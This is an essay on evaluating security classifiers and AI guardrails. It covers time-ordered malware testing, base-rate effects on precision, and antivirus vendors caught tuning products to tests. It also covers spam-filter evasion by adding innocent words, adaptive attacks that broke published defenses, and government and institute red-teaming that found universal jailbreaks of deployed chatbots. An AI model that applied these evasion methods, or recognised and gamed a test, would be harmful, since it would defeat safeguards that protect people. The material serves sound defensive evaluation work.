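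The retest covered two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. DREBIN assigns weights to a very large number of app features and adds up the weights, while MaMaDroid classifies apps by which of their functions call which others. In the time-ordered test, both were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The table shows F1 scores, and the last row is a calculation for comparison.

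| Detector | Random split, 10% malware | Time-ordered, 10% malware | Time-ordered, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| A program that flags everything | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

With a realistic share of malware, training on older apps and testing on newer ones lowers DREBIN's score by 33 points and MaMaDroid's by 51. The last column, where the loss seems to vanish, is almost useless for judging the detectors. In that column, 90 percent of both the training and the test apps are malicious, so a program that flags everything does about as well. The original MaMaDroid paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on a test with 86 percent malware.

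Some of the drop may come from having less training data. The time-ordered detectors trained on about 58,000 apps, compared with about 117,000 in each round of cross-validation. A longer study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also called *TESSERACT*, extended the data to 259,230 apps and the test period to four years, with detectors still trained only on apps from 2014. DREBIN's average F1 was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. The training set was the same throughout, so its size can't explain the decline from year to year.

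Scores in deployment may be even lower. Both studies left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, about 13 percent of the archive in the first study. These apps are probably among the hardest to classify, and a deployed detector would have to handle them.

### Three rules and a measure

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test. Every training item must be older than every test item. Within each test period, harmful and harmless items must come from the same span of time. The share of harmful items in the test must be close to the share in real use, although developers may choose a different share for training.

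The second rule guards against detectors using an app's age as a shortcut. If most of the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, the use of a function that Android introduced in between will predict that an app is harmless. The detector then partly learns to tell old apps from new ones, which raises its score on a test set with the same mismatch.

To sum up performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues define the *area under time*, or AUT. The tester scores the detector in each period, averages each pair of neighboring periods, and takes the mean of those averages. For scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ over *n* periods:

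AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] / (*n* − 1)

Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 over four periods. The averages of neighboring periods are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and their mean, the AUT, is 0.70. A detector that scored 0.70 in every period would have the same AUT, as would one with the first detector's scores in the reverse order, rising from 0.50 to 0.90. Testers should therefore publish the individual scores as well. A buyer of the first detector would care most about its latest score, 0.50, because that is the best guide to its future performance.

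AUT also depends on how long the test lasts. In the first study, a deep-learning detector that used DREBIN's features did about as well as DREBIN on a random split. Over two years, it had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN, even though DREBIN did better in the first few months. When Kan and colleagues ran the test over four years, the advantage disappeared, with 0.49 for deep learning and 0.50 for DREBIN.

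Other kinds of malware change more slowly. Kan and colleagues report an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months for a detector of Windows malware, and 0.97 over ten weeks for a detector of malicious PDF files. Ten weeks may be too short to show much change, and the makers of the Windows dataset deliberately put more evasive malware into its second year, so these figures are only a rough guide to how fast each kind changes. They do show that the rate of decline for Android doesn't necessarily hold in another field.

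Retraining recovers much of the loss. When Kan and colleagues added every new app to the training data each month, DREBIN's AUT over four years rose from 0.50 to 0.79, but this required 201,490 labels. Labeling only the 1 percent of apps with the least certain predictions, 1,993 in all, raised it to 0.63, nearly half the gain from labeling every app.

### Why rare threats produce so many false alarms

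The third rule matters even more for guardrails than for Android malware, because harmful requests are probably much rarer than malicious apps. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and its guardrail has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. The guardrail would flag 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

- It correctly flags 90 percent of 1,000 harmful requests, or 900.
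- It wrongly flags 1 percent of 999,000 harmless requests, or 9,990.
- Its precision is 900 / (900 + 9,990), or 8.3 percent.

The same guardrail would have a precision of 98.9 percent and an F1 of 0.94 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but its F1 on the service's traffic is 0.15. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the service does with flagged requests. If a slower and more accurate system checks them again, about 12 checks for each harmful request found may be reasonable. If the service blocks them, it wrongly turns away nearly 10,000 people.

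A tester who has only a balanced benchmark can still estimate precision for real traffic. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of harmful requests in the traffic, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). However, *f* is hard to measure accurately enough. To reach 50 percent precision in the example, the guardrail would need a false positive rate of about 0.09 percent. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred harmless items, and a guardrail that flags none of 500 such items could still have a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent, or 6,000 false alarms in a million requests.

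*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists neglect of this calculation as one of ten common errors. Three of the researchers had also worked on the first *TESSERACT* study. The team reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the errors, wholly or partly, in every one. The most common was sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem, in 90 percent of the papers. The second was data snooping, where a system trains on information it wouldn't have in practice, in 73 percent. Data snooping includes training on data from the future and tuning on the test set.

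The 30 papers are not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for security research in general. The researchers contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their paper might have at least one of the problems.

Arp and colleagues also showed that the source of the data can greatly affect results, even without any difference in time. They trained DREBIN on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4 percent of the malware. When the malicious apps came from Google's store too, it caught 84.6 percent. In the first experiment, the web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. The problem was hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent because most of the apps were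 harmless.

They also warn against removing items with uncertain labels from the test data. This is a fair criticism of the gap in the two *TESSERACT* datasets and of guardrail benchmarks that keep only requests on which all raters agree.

### Time order in a current malware benchmark

Malware benchmarks now reflect some of these lessons. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 3.2 million files collected over 64 weeks, 50,500 from each week. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing. The researchers discarded near copies within each week and waited at least 90 days before taking the final antivirus verdicts, since antivirus products often recognize new malware only after an update.

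The benchmark also has two harder tests. One uses malware from 75 families that appear in the last 12 weeks but not in the training data. The other, the challenge set, contains 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first and at least five later detected. The table shows how one standard classifier did on each test, with the same 303,000 harmless files every time. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

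| Malware in the test | Share of malware | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| New families only | 0.9% | not reported | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.954 | 0.572 |

The paper's text gives the first AUC as 0.995, but either figure is nearly perfect. As Joyce and colleagues note, time order alone evidently does little harm to the classifier's performance over 12 weeks. Most of the new malware belonged to families the classifier had been trained on.

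The areas in the last column are harder to compare because they depend on each test's share of malware. Random guessing would get about 0.50 on the first test but only 0.02 on the challenge set, so the fall from 0.997 to 0.572 exaggerates the difference. AUC doesn't depend on that share, so it is a fairer comparison. The classifier ranks a harmless file above a malicious one in about one of every 320 pairs on the first test and one of every 22 on the challenge set. The challenge set is also clearly harder than the new families, since the classifier got a much lower area on it despite its larger share of malware.

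However, the challenge set tests more than how well a detector handles newer files. Its files come from all 64 weeks, so many are no newer than the training data. They are hard to detect because they resemble harmless files, or at least differ from the malware that antivirus products could already recognize. A detector can therefore do well on next month's ordinary threats and still miss the few designed to evade detection.

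### Testing the product that people use

A realistic test set is of little use if the tested product differs from the one on people's computers. On April 30, 2015, three antivirus testers accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of submitting products that differed in this way. According to their joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, every product Qihoo submitted had a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, switched on and Qihoo's own QVM engine switched off. As far as the testers could determine, the public versions in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings, which the testers said would give users "a considerably lower level of protection" and more false positives. They revoked all of Qihoo's certifications and rankings for the year.

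The testers reported that Qihoo had confirmed the difference after several requests and had also admitted to adjusting other settings for the tests, such as sending online lookups to servers closer to the labs. Qihoo 360 denied any wrongdoing. It said that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product and that the labs had confirmed it. It said it had turned the outside engine off for the public because most of its users had less powerful machines. The company also maintained that none of the allegations showed its protection to be lower than in the tests, as He (2015) reports in *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations*. This conflicts directly with the testers' statement. Qihoo then withdrew from the tests and called their standards outdated, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software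 dispute*.

The case against Tencent, another Chinese company, came a few days later and concerned AV-TEST's performance test, which measures how much a product slows a computer down. *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (Cluley, 2015) reprints the testers' statement, which describes optimizations "clearly designed to improve their ratings" in that test. The testers had found these in all recent public versions, so Tencent had not supplied a special version for the labs. They said the changes did little for ordinary users and could even weaken their protection, and they revoked the affected awards.

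AV-TEST had earlier reported that another company besides Qihoo was skipping certain files and processes because of their names. Tencent's performance fell significantly when the testers renamed their tools, according to iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*. During the Qihoo investigation, the testers had also found markers with the names of test labs in products from Tencent and its rival Baidu. They saw no evidence that the markers gave either product a significant advantage, and they accepted Tencent's explanation, saying that both companies had good reasons for the markers.

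Neither problem had shown up in ordinary scores. CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015) points out that both companies were among the top six in AV-TEST's results that March. One reader of Cluley's article blamed the testers, arguing that they should have been changing the file names all along. That seems reasonable, whatever Tencent intended. Changing a detail that shouldn't matter and rerunning the test takes little effort, and it would also catch a product whose developers had tuned it to the test by accident.

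Evaluators of guardrails can take the same precautions. A developer can change a guardrail's threshold, policy text and model version between the test and the release, much as Qihoo's product had different engines switched on for testing and for release. Evaluators should test the version that customers receive, with its default settings, and record both. They should also vary the formatting and surrounding instructions of the test items, so that the system can't recognize the test by its form.

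### Running a time-ordered test on a guardrail

A company with dated logs can apply the *TESSERACT* rules fairly directly. It might train a guardrail on requests up to December, using the last few months of that period to choose the version and the threshold. It would then score each month's requests from January to June without making further changes. Harmful and harmless requests should come from the same months and the same product. Otherwise, if the harmless requests are newer, the guardrail may learn to treat any mention of a recent event as a sign that a request is harmless.

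The tester needs enough harmful items from each month. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 apps per period. If 10 percent are malware, that gives 100 malicious apps, which is still too few for a small monthly change to mean much. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful request. The tester therefore needs a random sample of traffic to measure false positives and a separate collection of harmful requests to measure recall.

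That collection has to include requests that the current guardrail missed. If reviewers look only at what it flagged, its recall will appear to be 100 percent. User reports, abuse investigations and a second, unrelated detector can turn up misses. A company could keep these as a challenge set like the one in EMBER2024. Such a set is useful for comparing new guardrails with each other, but comparing them with the old one would be unfair because the old one, by definition, fails on the whole set.

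Recall could fall over time simply because the later requests are harder. To check, the tester can train a second guardrail on the same number of items, drawn from the whole period but excluding the test items, and score both guardrails on the same later requests. If the original guardrail catches 60 percent and the second catches 80, the age of the original's training data probably explains the 20-point difference.

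Unlike DREBIN, guardrails usually start from a general language model already trained on a large amount of internet text. If that text runs to the middle of 2025, it may include jailbreaks posted that spring, even if the guardrail's own training data ends in 2024. A clean test would have to use only jailbreaks that first appeared after both dates.

### Where the comparison with malware fails

Pendlebury and colleagues consider good results on old malware misleading, because a detector that can detect one variant should detect the others. They want researchers to concentrate on new threats, but this would be a mistake for guardrails. A request for help with fraud is as harmful today as it was five years ago, and anyone can still send it in the same words. Testers therefore also need a fixed set of old requests to run after every update.

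Suppose retraining on recent traffic raises a guardrail's recall on new kinds of harmful requests from 60 to 80 percent but lowers it on old kinds from 90 to 75. If old kinds still make up 80 percent of harmful traffic, overall recall falls from 84 to 76 percent. A test with only new kinds of requests would show a large improvement.

It is also hard to say when a wording first appeared. VirusTotal identifies each file by a digital fingerprint and records when someone first submitted it, but a request has no fingerprint that survives a paraphrase. A jailbreak may circulate privately for months before anyone publishes it, so a benchmark's release date gives only the latest date its items could have been written. Synthetic requests have an exact date of creation, but a language model wrote them by imitating older text.

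A prompt's date sometimes hardly matters. People had surely asked about crimes in the past tense long before Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested such requests in 2024, so a time-ordered split could easily have missed that weakness. Young's comparison of public and new prompts also does not isolate the effect of age, since the two sets differ in style and source.

Labels for files and requests also change for different reasons. The label on a suspicious file tends to become more reliable as antivirus companies study the file, which is why Joyce and colleagues waited. Requests are labeled according to a policy, which the developer may rewrite halfway through the test. The tester should then relabel the requests from every period under one version of the policy. Otherwise recall could fall in March only because a new rule took effect that month.

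Recorded requests also depend on the filter that was running when people wrote them. Attackers who adapt to a filter would have written different requests if they had faced a different one. A new filter may therefore do well on six months of logged attacks because the attackers were trying to get past the old one.

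## Testing against opponents who adapt: spam filters and after

A spam filter that does well on recorded messages can do much worse once spammers respond to it. Spammers can often find out which messages get through, and changing the text takes them almost no effort. Researchers began measuring this effect in the early 2000s, as filters that learn from labeled mail became popular.

### How a naive Bayes filter works

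A *naive Bayes* filter is built from a collection of spam and a collection of legitimate mail. For each word, it divides the word's rate in spam by its rate in legitimate mail to get a *likelihood ratio*. A word that occurs in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate mail has a ratio of 20, and a word half as common in spam as in legitimate mail has a ratio of 0.5. To judge a message, the filter multiplies the general odds that a message is spam by the ratio for each word. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent evidence.

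Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1, and a message contains three suspicious words with ratios of 20, 10 and 5.

- The three words raise the odds to 20 × 10 × 5, or 1,000 to 1 for spam.
- The sender adds ten innocent words with a ratio of 0.5 each, which multiply the odds by 0.5¹⁰, or 1/1,024.
- The odds are now 1,000/1,024, or about 1 to 1, so the filter can no longer tell whether the message is spam.

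The sales pitch hasn't changed at all.

The programmer Paul Graham helped make such filters popular. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter built from about 4,000 messages each of spam and legitimate mail. It judged each new message by the fifteen words with the most extreme spam probabilities. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. A rule that flagged every message containing the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of the spam but also flagged 1.2 percent of the legitimate mail.

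These figures were a poor guide to how well the filter would work once many people used it, because spammers had written the old messages with other filters in mind and had little reason to add words that this one would treat as innocent.

Graham recognized the problem and asked how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how the filter worked. He was optimistic partly because the filter keeps learning, so a deliberate misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word. Each user would also have a separate filter, and a spammer wouldn't know which words were innocent for each person. One spam message did get past Graham's filter because it happened to contain programming terms and a friend's name. Five of these words had the lowest probability the filter allowed, 0.01, and together they divided the odds of spam by 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion. For most other people,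 the same words would have been neutral.

### Filter and sender as players in a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled spam filtering as a game between the filter and the sender. The filter gains points for correct verdicts and loses them for incorrect ones. The sender gains points for each spam message delivered but loses points for each change to the text. In their main experiments, the sender gained 20 points for a delivered message and lost 1 for each added word, so it would add at most about 20 words.

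The process starts with an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The sender then finds the cheapest changes that would get each message through, and leaves the message unchanged if they would cost more than delivery is worth. Finally, the filter computes which original spam messages the sender could have turned into the one it received, and includes their probabilities when it classifies the message.

The researchers tested this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows the results when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

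| Sender's changes | Filter | Spam missed, out of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 94 | 2 |
| Added words | Ordinary | 481 | 2 |
| Added words | Adjusted for the sender | 93 | 0 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 2 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | Adjusted for the sender | 164 | 1 |

When the sender adds words, the filter's recall falls from 80 percent to zero. Adjusting the filter brings it back to 81 percent. Both results depend on strong assumptions, which give a large advantage to whoever moves last. The sender knows everything about the ordinary filter. The adjusted filter is built with exact knowledge of how the sender will respond, and the sender doesn't know that the filter has changed.

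The adjustment could also create a weakness. The researchers' formula assigns a message zero probability of being spam if the ordinary filter would catch it and the sender could easily have disguised it, because a rational sender would have done so. A careless spammer who sent the original message might therefore get through. This is another reason to keep old threats in the test set after adapting a defense to new ones.

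Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, assuming for simplicity that the sender always treated the filter as naive Bayes. When the sender could add words, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels. Once spam was full of certain innocent words, the filter began to count them as evidence of spam, so the sender dropped them. The words then became innocent again, and the sender went back to using them. A tester's conclusion would therefore have depended on whether the test stopped after an even or odd number of rounds.

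### The more accurate filter was easier to fool

A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* replaced the all-knowing sender with more realistic ones. Some had to guess which words would help, while others could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to different users. Both filters give each word a weight, but the maximum entropy filter sets the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible.

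With both filters set to block 10 percent of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent fewer spam messages than the other. It would clearly have scored better on an ordinary benchmark. The next table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

| What the sender can do | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words added | Maximum entropy: test messages |
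|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Test words in a short search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Test words in a long search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter still looks slightly better than naive Bayes against a sender who can only guess, but it is much worse against one who can send test messages, because it gives some words very large weights and the sender can find them. Limiting the size of the weights meant the sender needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

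The results for guessing somewhat understate how many words a sender would need. Lowd and Meek tried four sources of ordinary English and reported the best one for each filter, but the best source against one filter was the worst against the other. A sender who chose wrongly would have needed 257 words against naive Bayes or 735 against maximum entropy. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them.

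Lowd and Meek also measured the effect of retraining. When the sender could add up to 100 words per message from lists found by testing, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63 to 87 percent less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99 percent less. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with 5,000 additional messages in which the spam contained these words. Afterward, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, whether or not the sender added words.

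Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective, but it would probably work less well in practice than in their experiment. The spam in the final test used words from the same lists as the spam in the retraining data, so the retrained filters were never tested against a sender who had found new words. The researchers also used test results to choose how heavily to weight the new training messages. They acknowledge that the benefit depends on which side is faster, and they "assume (and hope!)" that it is the filter.

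### Testing filters on mail in sequence

If a filter relies on retraining, a test should measure how well it learns. The Spam Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, did this from 2005 to 2007. The organizers gave each filter messages one at a time, in chronological order. The filter labeled each message as spam or legitimate and gave it a score. The filter then received the correct label and could learn from it before the next message arrived.

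This design preserves time order without a separate training period, since the filter must judge each message before learning its label. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) reports results for 53 filters on four main collections totaling 318,482 messages. The filter that ranked messages best overall wrongly blocked 0.38 percent of legitimate mail and missed 1.24 percent of spam. But in one small mailbox, the same filter missed 11.74 percent of spam, so the average was a poor guide for that user.

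Building the test required some of the same precautions as building a guardrail benchmark. Few people will publish their email, so the public collection combined messages from the energy company Enron, released by a government investigation, with spam from 2005. The organizers altered the spam to look as if Enron employees had received it in 2001 and 2002. They then searched the word lists of two trained filters for signs of the alteration and found a few, such as incorrect daylight saving time, that filters could have used as shortcuts to identify spam.

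User feedback was also an unreliable source of test labels. In one private mailbox, the user's existing filter and the user's own corrections left 421 spam messages labeled as legitimate. If the organizers had kept those errors, the measured false positive rates of the best filters would have been more than ten times too high.

In 2006 the organizers also tested what happens when the correct labels arrive late, since people often read their mail in batches. The average delay was 500 to 1,000 messages, depending on the collection, and it changed which filter was best (Cormack 2006, *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*). With immediate feedback, the leading filter ranked a legitimate message as more spam-like than a spam message in about one of 3,400 pairs, compared with one of 2,700 for a filter from Tufts University. With delayed feedback, its error rate rose to one in 520, and the Tufts filter's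 rose to one in 930. The 2007 test added users who never report errors and filters that can request only a limited number of labels (Cormack 2007, *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*).

After comparing the first two years of TREC's spam tests, Cormack concluded that the newer mail was no harder to filter and that spammers had not defeated filters. TREC measured how quickly a filter adapts to changing mail, but the sequence of messages was fixed in advance, so spammers could not respond to the filters being tested. Cormack and Lynam fixed the sequence so that others could repeat the experiment, which is much harder when the test items depend on the defense.

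### What kept spam manageable

Large email services couldn't rely on a fixed text classifier. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes Google's system, which combined learned rules with a reputation for each sender, calculated from automatic verdicts and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Reputations could change quickly, and the system immediately labeled mail from the worst senders as spam. The system had to be this fast because the source and content of a concentrated campaign could change every hour.

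Mike Hearn, who had worked on Gmail's abuse team, gave a more detailed account after leaving Google. In *Google End-to-End plans on using key directories with a CT-like verification protocol* (2014), Hearn estimated that the reputations of sending addresses and linked websites identify perhaps 90 percent or more of spam, and that text analysis catches comparatively little. Spammers have to pay for internet addresses and domain names but can reword a message for almost nothing.

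*Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (Hearn, 2014) explains why reputation systems were hard for spammers to evade. If a message from an unknown address contained a link with a bad reputation, the address got a bad reputation too, and an unknown link sent from a bad address was treated the same way. Spammers therefore had to replace everything at once, and a single mistake could waste the money spent on the rest. The first version took hours to calculate reputations, which let spammers stay ahead of it, so engineers replaced it with one that updated continuously.

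User reports were also unreliable. Taylor and colleagues note that many people rarely or never report spam. If fewer than half of recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless training process could treat most of those messages as legitimate. Spammers also opened accounts to mark their own messages as "not spam". Gmail had to make accounts harder to obtain in bulk, which, according to Hearn, raised their black-market price from $25 to about $100 per thousand.

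These accounts come from people who worked on the system, and they don't include a controlled comparison of its parts. TREC can't provide one either, because its filters had no access to outside resources such as lists of known spammers. The approach has lasted, though, and Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists user input, internet addresses, domains and sender authentication as the factors its filters consider.

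Like the operator of a spam filter, a company that runs a guardrail can retrain regularly, keep a history for each account and make new accounts hard to obtain in bulk. User reports are harder to get. Spam usually annoys the person who receives it, which gives them a reason to report it, but someone who obtains harmful help from a chatbot wanted that answer.

Spammers need large volumes to make money, so a filter that stops most messages can make spamming unprofitable. But for some harmful requests, the person may need only one answer.

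### The same lesson in machine learning

Defenses for image classifiers had the same problem. They were meant to stop tiny changes to an image from causing a wrong label, and many published defenses did well against existing attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defenses from a leading conference. Seven relied on an effect that hid errors from standard tests but did not remove them. Attacks designed for each defense completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

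By 2020, many developers knew that they should test against an adaptive attacker. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defenses whose developers had tried to do this, and defeated all thirteen. The researchers chose them as instructive examples, so the result isn't an estimate of how many defenses fail. It does show that a developer's claim to have tested adaptive attacks can mean very little, since the people who built a defense may not think of the best way to defeat it.

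In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that twelve published language-model defenses did far worse against adaptive attackers than in their original tests.

### Choosing the opponent

Before an adaptive test, the tester has to decide what the opponent knows. An outsider might know only roughly how a guardrail works. A customer of a hosted product can usually see whether the system answered and, with some products, also a score. If the guardrail's weights are public, the tester should assume the opponent has a copy.

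Graham wanted filters to work even if spammers knew exactly how they worked, whereas Hearn says that secrecy served Gmail well. A tester can accommodate both views by running the test twice, giving the opponent only the information a customer has the first time and full knowledge of the defense the second. If the opponent achieves 5 percent of its goals in the first test and 60 percent in the second, most of the protection depends on secrecy, and a leak would be serious. Even small details can help an opponent. Taylor and colleagues decided against sorting users' spam folders by score because spammers who tested their own messages would have learned from the order.

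The number of tries can change which defense looks better, as it did for the two Hotmail filters. Testers should report the success rate after, for example, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, and say whether the opponent saw the result of each try before making the next. A thousand prompts prepared in advance are a much weaker test than a thousand tries that each build on the last. Adding random errors to a defense's answers doesn't necessarily protect it, because, as Lowd and Meek point out, an opponent can repeat a test and average the results.

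Attempts also cost money, and how much is too much depends on what the opponent stands to gain. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. If an email service closes each account after 50 test messages, the long search against the naive Bayes filter would take about 1,240 accounts. These would cost $31 or $124 at the two Gmail prices that Hearn gives, and even the higher price would hardly deter a serious spammer. For a guardrail, the tester should also count staff time and computing costs, which can easily exceed the price of the accounts. Tests of released products can provide measured costs.

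The tester should decide when to stop before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer may stop while the defense still looks good, and a critic may continue until it fails. The tester can set a fixed budget for every goal, or continue until a set number of further tries produces no new successes, up to a maximum budget. If the opponent fails on all of 100 goals tested, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent for similar goals with the same opponent and budget. It could be much higher for an opponent with a better method of attack.

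If an opponent never defeats the defense, the opponent may just be weak. To check, the tester can give the same opponent the same budget against a defense with a known weakness. If it fails there too, its failure against the new defense is little evidence that the new defense works. Ideally, a team that didn't build the defense should run the test and be rewarded for defeating it. The developer must also keep the threshold fixed and report the false positive rate.

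### When every defense eventually fails

A reasonable objection to adaptive testing is that an opponent with unlimited knowledge, time and money will defeat almost any defense. A test that every defense fails can't distinguish good defenses from useless ones, and it may discourage companies from using a defense that would stop most real misuse. Spam filtering supports part of this objection. Lowd and Meek concluded that no spam filter was safe, yet email remained usable.

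But this is mainly an argument against testing with an unlimited budget and reporting only whether the defense failed. Suppose each try costs 10 cents, and defense A fails after 20 tries while defense B fails after 20,000. Both are "broken", but defeating A costs $2 and defeating B costs $2,000. B would be good enough against someone who expects to gain $50, but not against someone who expects to gain $10,000. Testing with a very large budget is still useful for checking a claim that nobody can defeat the defense.

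Setting a limited budget is risky because a developer can choose one that the defense happens to survive. The budget should be based on the people and harms the deployer is worried about, and on whether opponents share what they learn. If one person spends $2,000 to defeat B and 1,000 others can reuse the method before the company fixes the weakness, the cost is only $2 per person, the same as for A.

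## Testing defenses after release

Before release, a developer decides who tests a defense, what they try to make the model do, and how long they have. After release, anyone with an account can attack the defense, often for a purpose the developer hadn't planned for, and can tell others what worked. Users also interact with the whole product, including any classifiers and account monitoring around the model, so testing the model alone may not show what they can get from the product.

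### What release adds

Testing before release is usually short. One entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine groups that tested a developer's systems and puts the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator at two to three weeks. A source quoted in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) said independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model and now sometimes get as little as five days. By contrast, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models in a 12-day public contest in November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

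Developers also sometimes weaken a model's safeguards for testing, as OpenAI did with the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes sense for learning what the model can do, but the results don't show how well the public version is protected.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has several layers of protection. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained the model to decline dangerous requests, added classifiers that check requests and answers, and looks for patterns of misuse in past conversations. If a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic also keeps customer data for 30 days to help investigate attacks. A test that sends requests directly to the model would miss most of these layers. Even a test of the full product can give a wrong result if the judge mistakes the less capable model's answer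 for Fable's.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested four whole products in spring 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removed answers and suspended accounts, but each platform still gave them feasible information for an attack in less than 12 hours. Two of the attack plans involved explosives and two involved the electrical grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It notes that the information wasn't new, although the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

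One plan per platform shows that a failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is, and the companies may have changed their products since. But the tests do show why counting triggered safeguards isn't enough, because the logs would have recorded the defenses working even though the investigators got what they wanted.

### Hours of expert effort

The broadest evidence from expert testers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organization that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and look for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that work across a range of harmful requests. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they have found one for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

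Every system fails eventually, so the institute compares them by how long an expert needs to find a way to defeat each one. Xander Davies gave further examples in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
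| One model, other harms and in-scope biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The improvement of about 40-fold over six months is real progress, but the ratio depends heavily on which attacks were already available. The testers broke the older model with a publicly known attack but had to develop their own for the newer one. If the older model's developer had blocked that attack, the testers might have needed hours for it too. Expert time is also an inconsistent measure because the experts improve. Davies reports that the institute's attacks become more sophisticated whenever defenses do, so what took seven hours in 2025 might have taken the same team much longer a year earlier. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert.

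The comparison within a single model matters more for judging a benchmark score. Protection against the harms the developer had concentrated on took about 30 times as long to defeat as protection against other harms. A developer could accurately publish the five-hour result and still give readers the wrong impression of the rest of the product. Davies thinks this helps explain why a model can look robust in its developer's documentation while people post its failures online soon after release.

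Protection is uneven even within a well-defended category. UK AISI's testers found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A test that used only a few example requests from the category could easily miss those requests.

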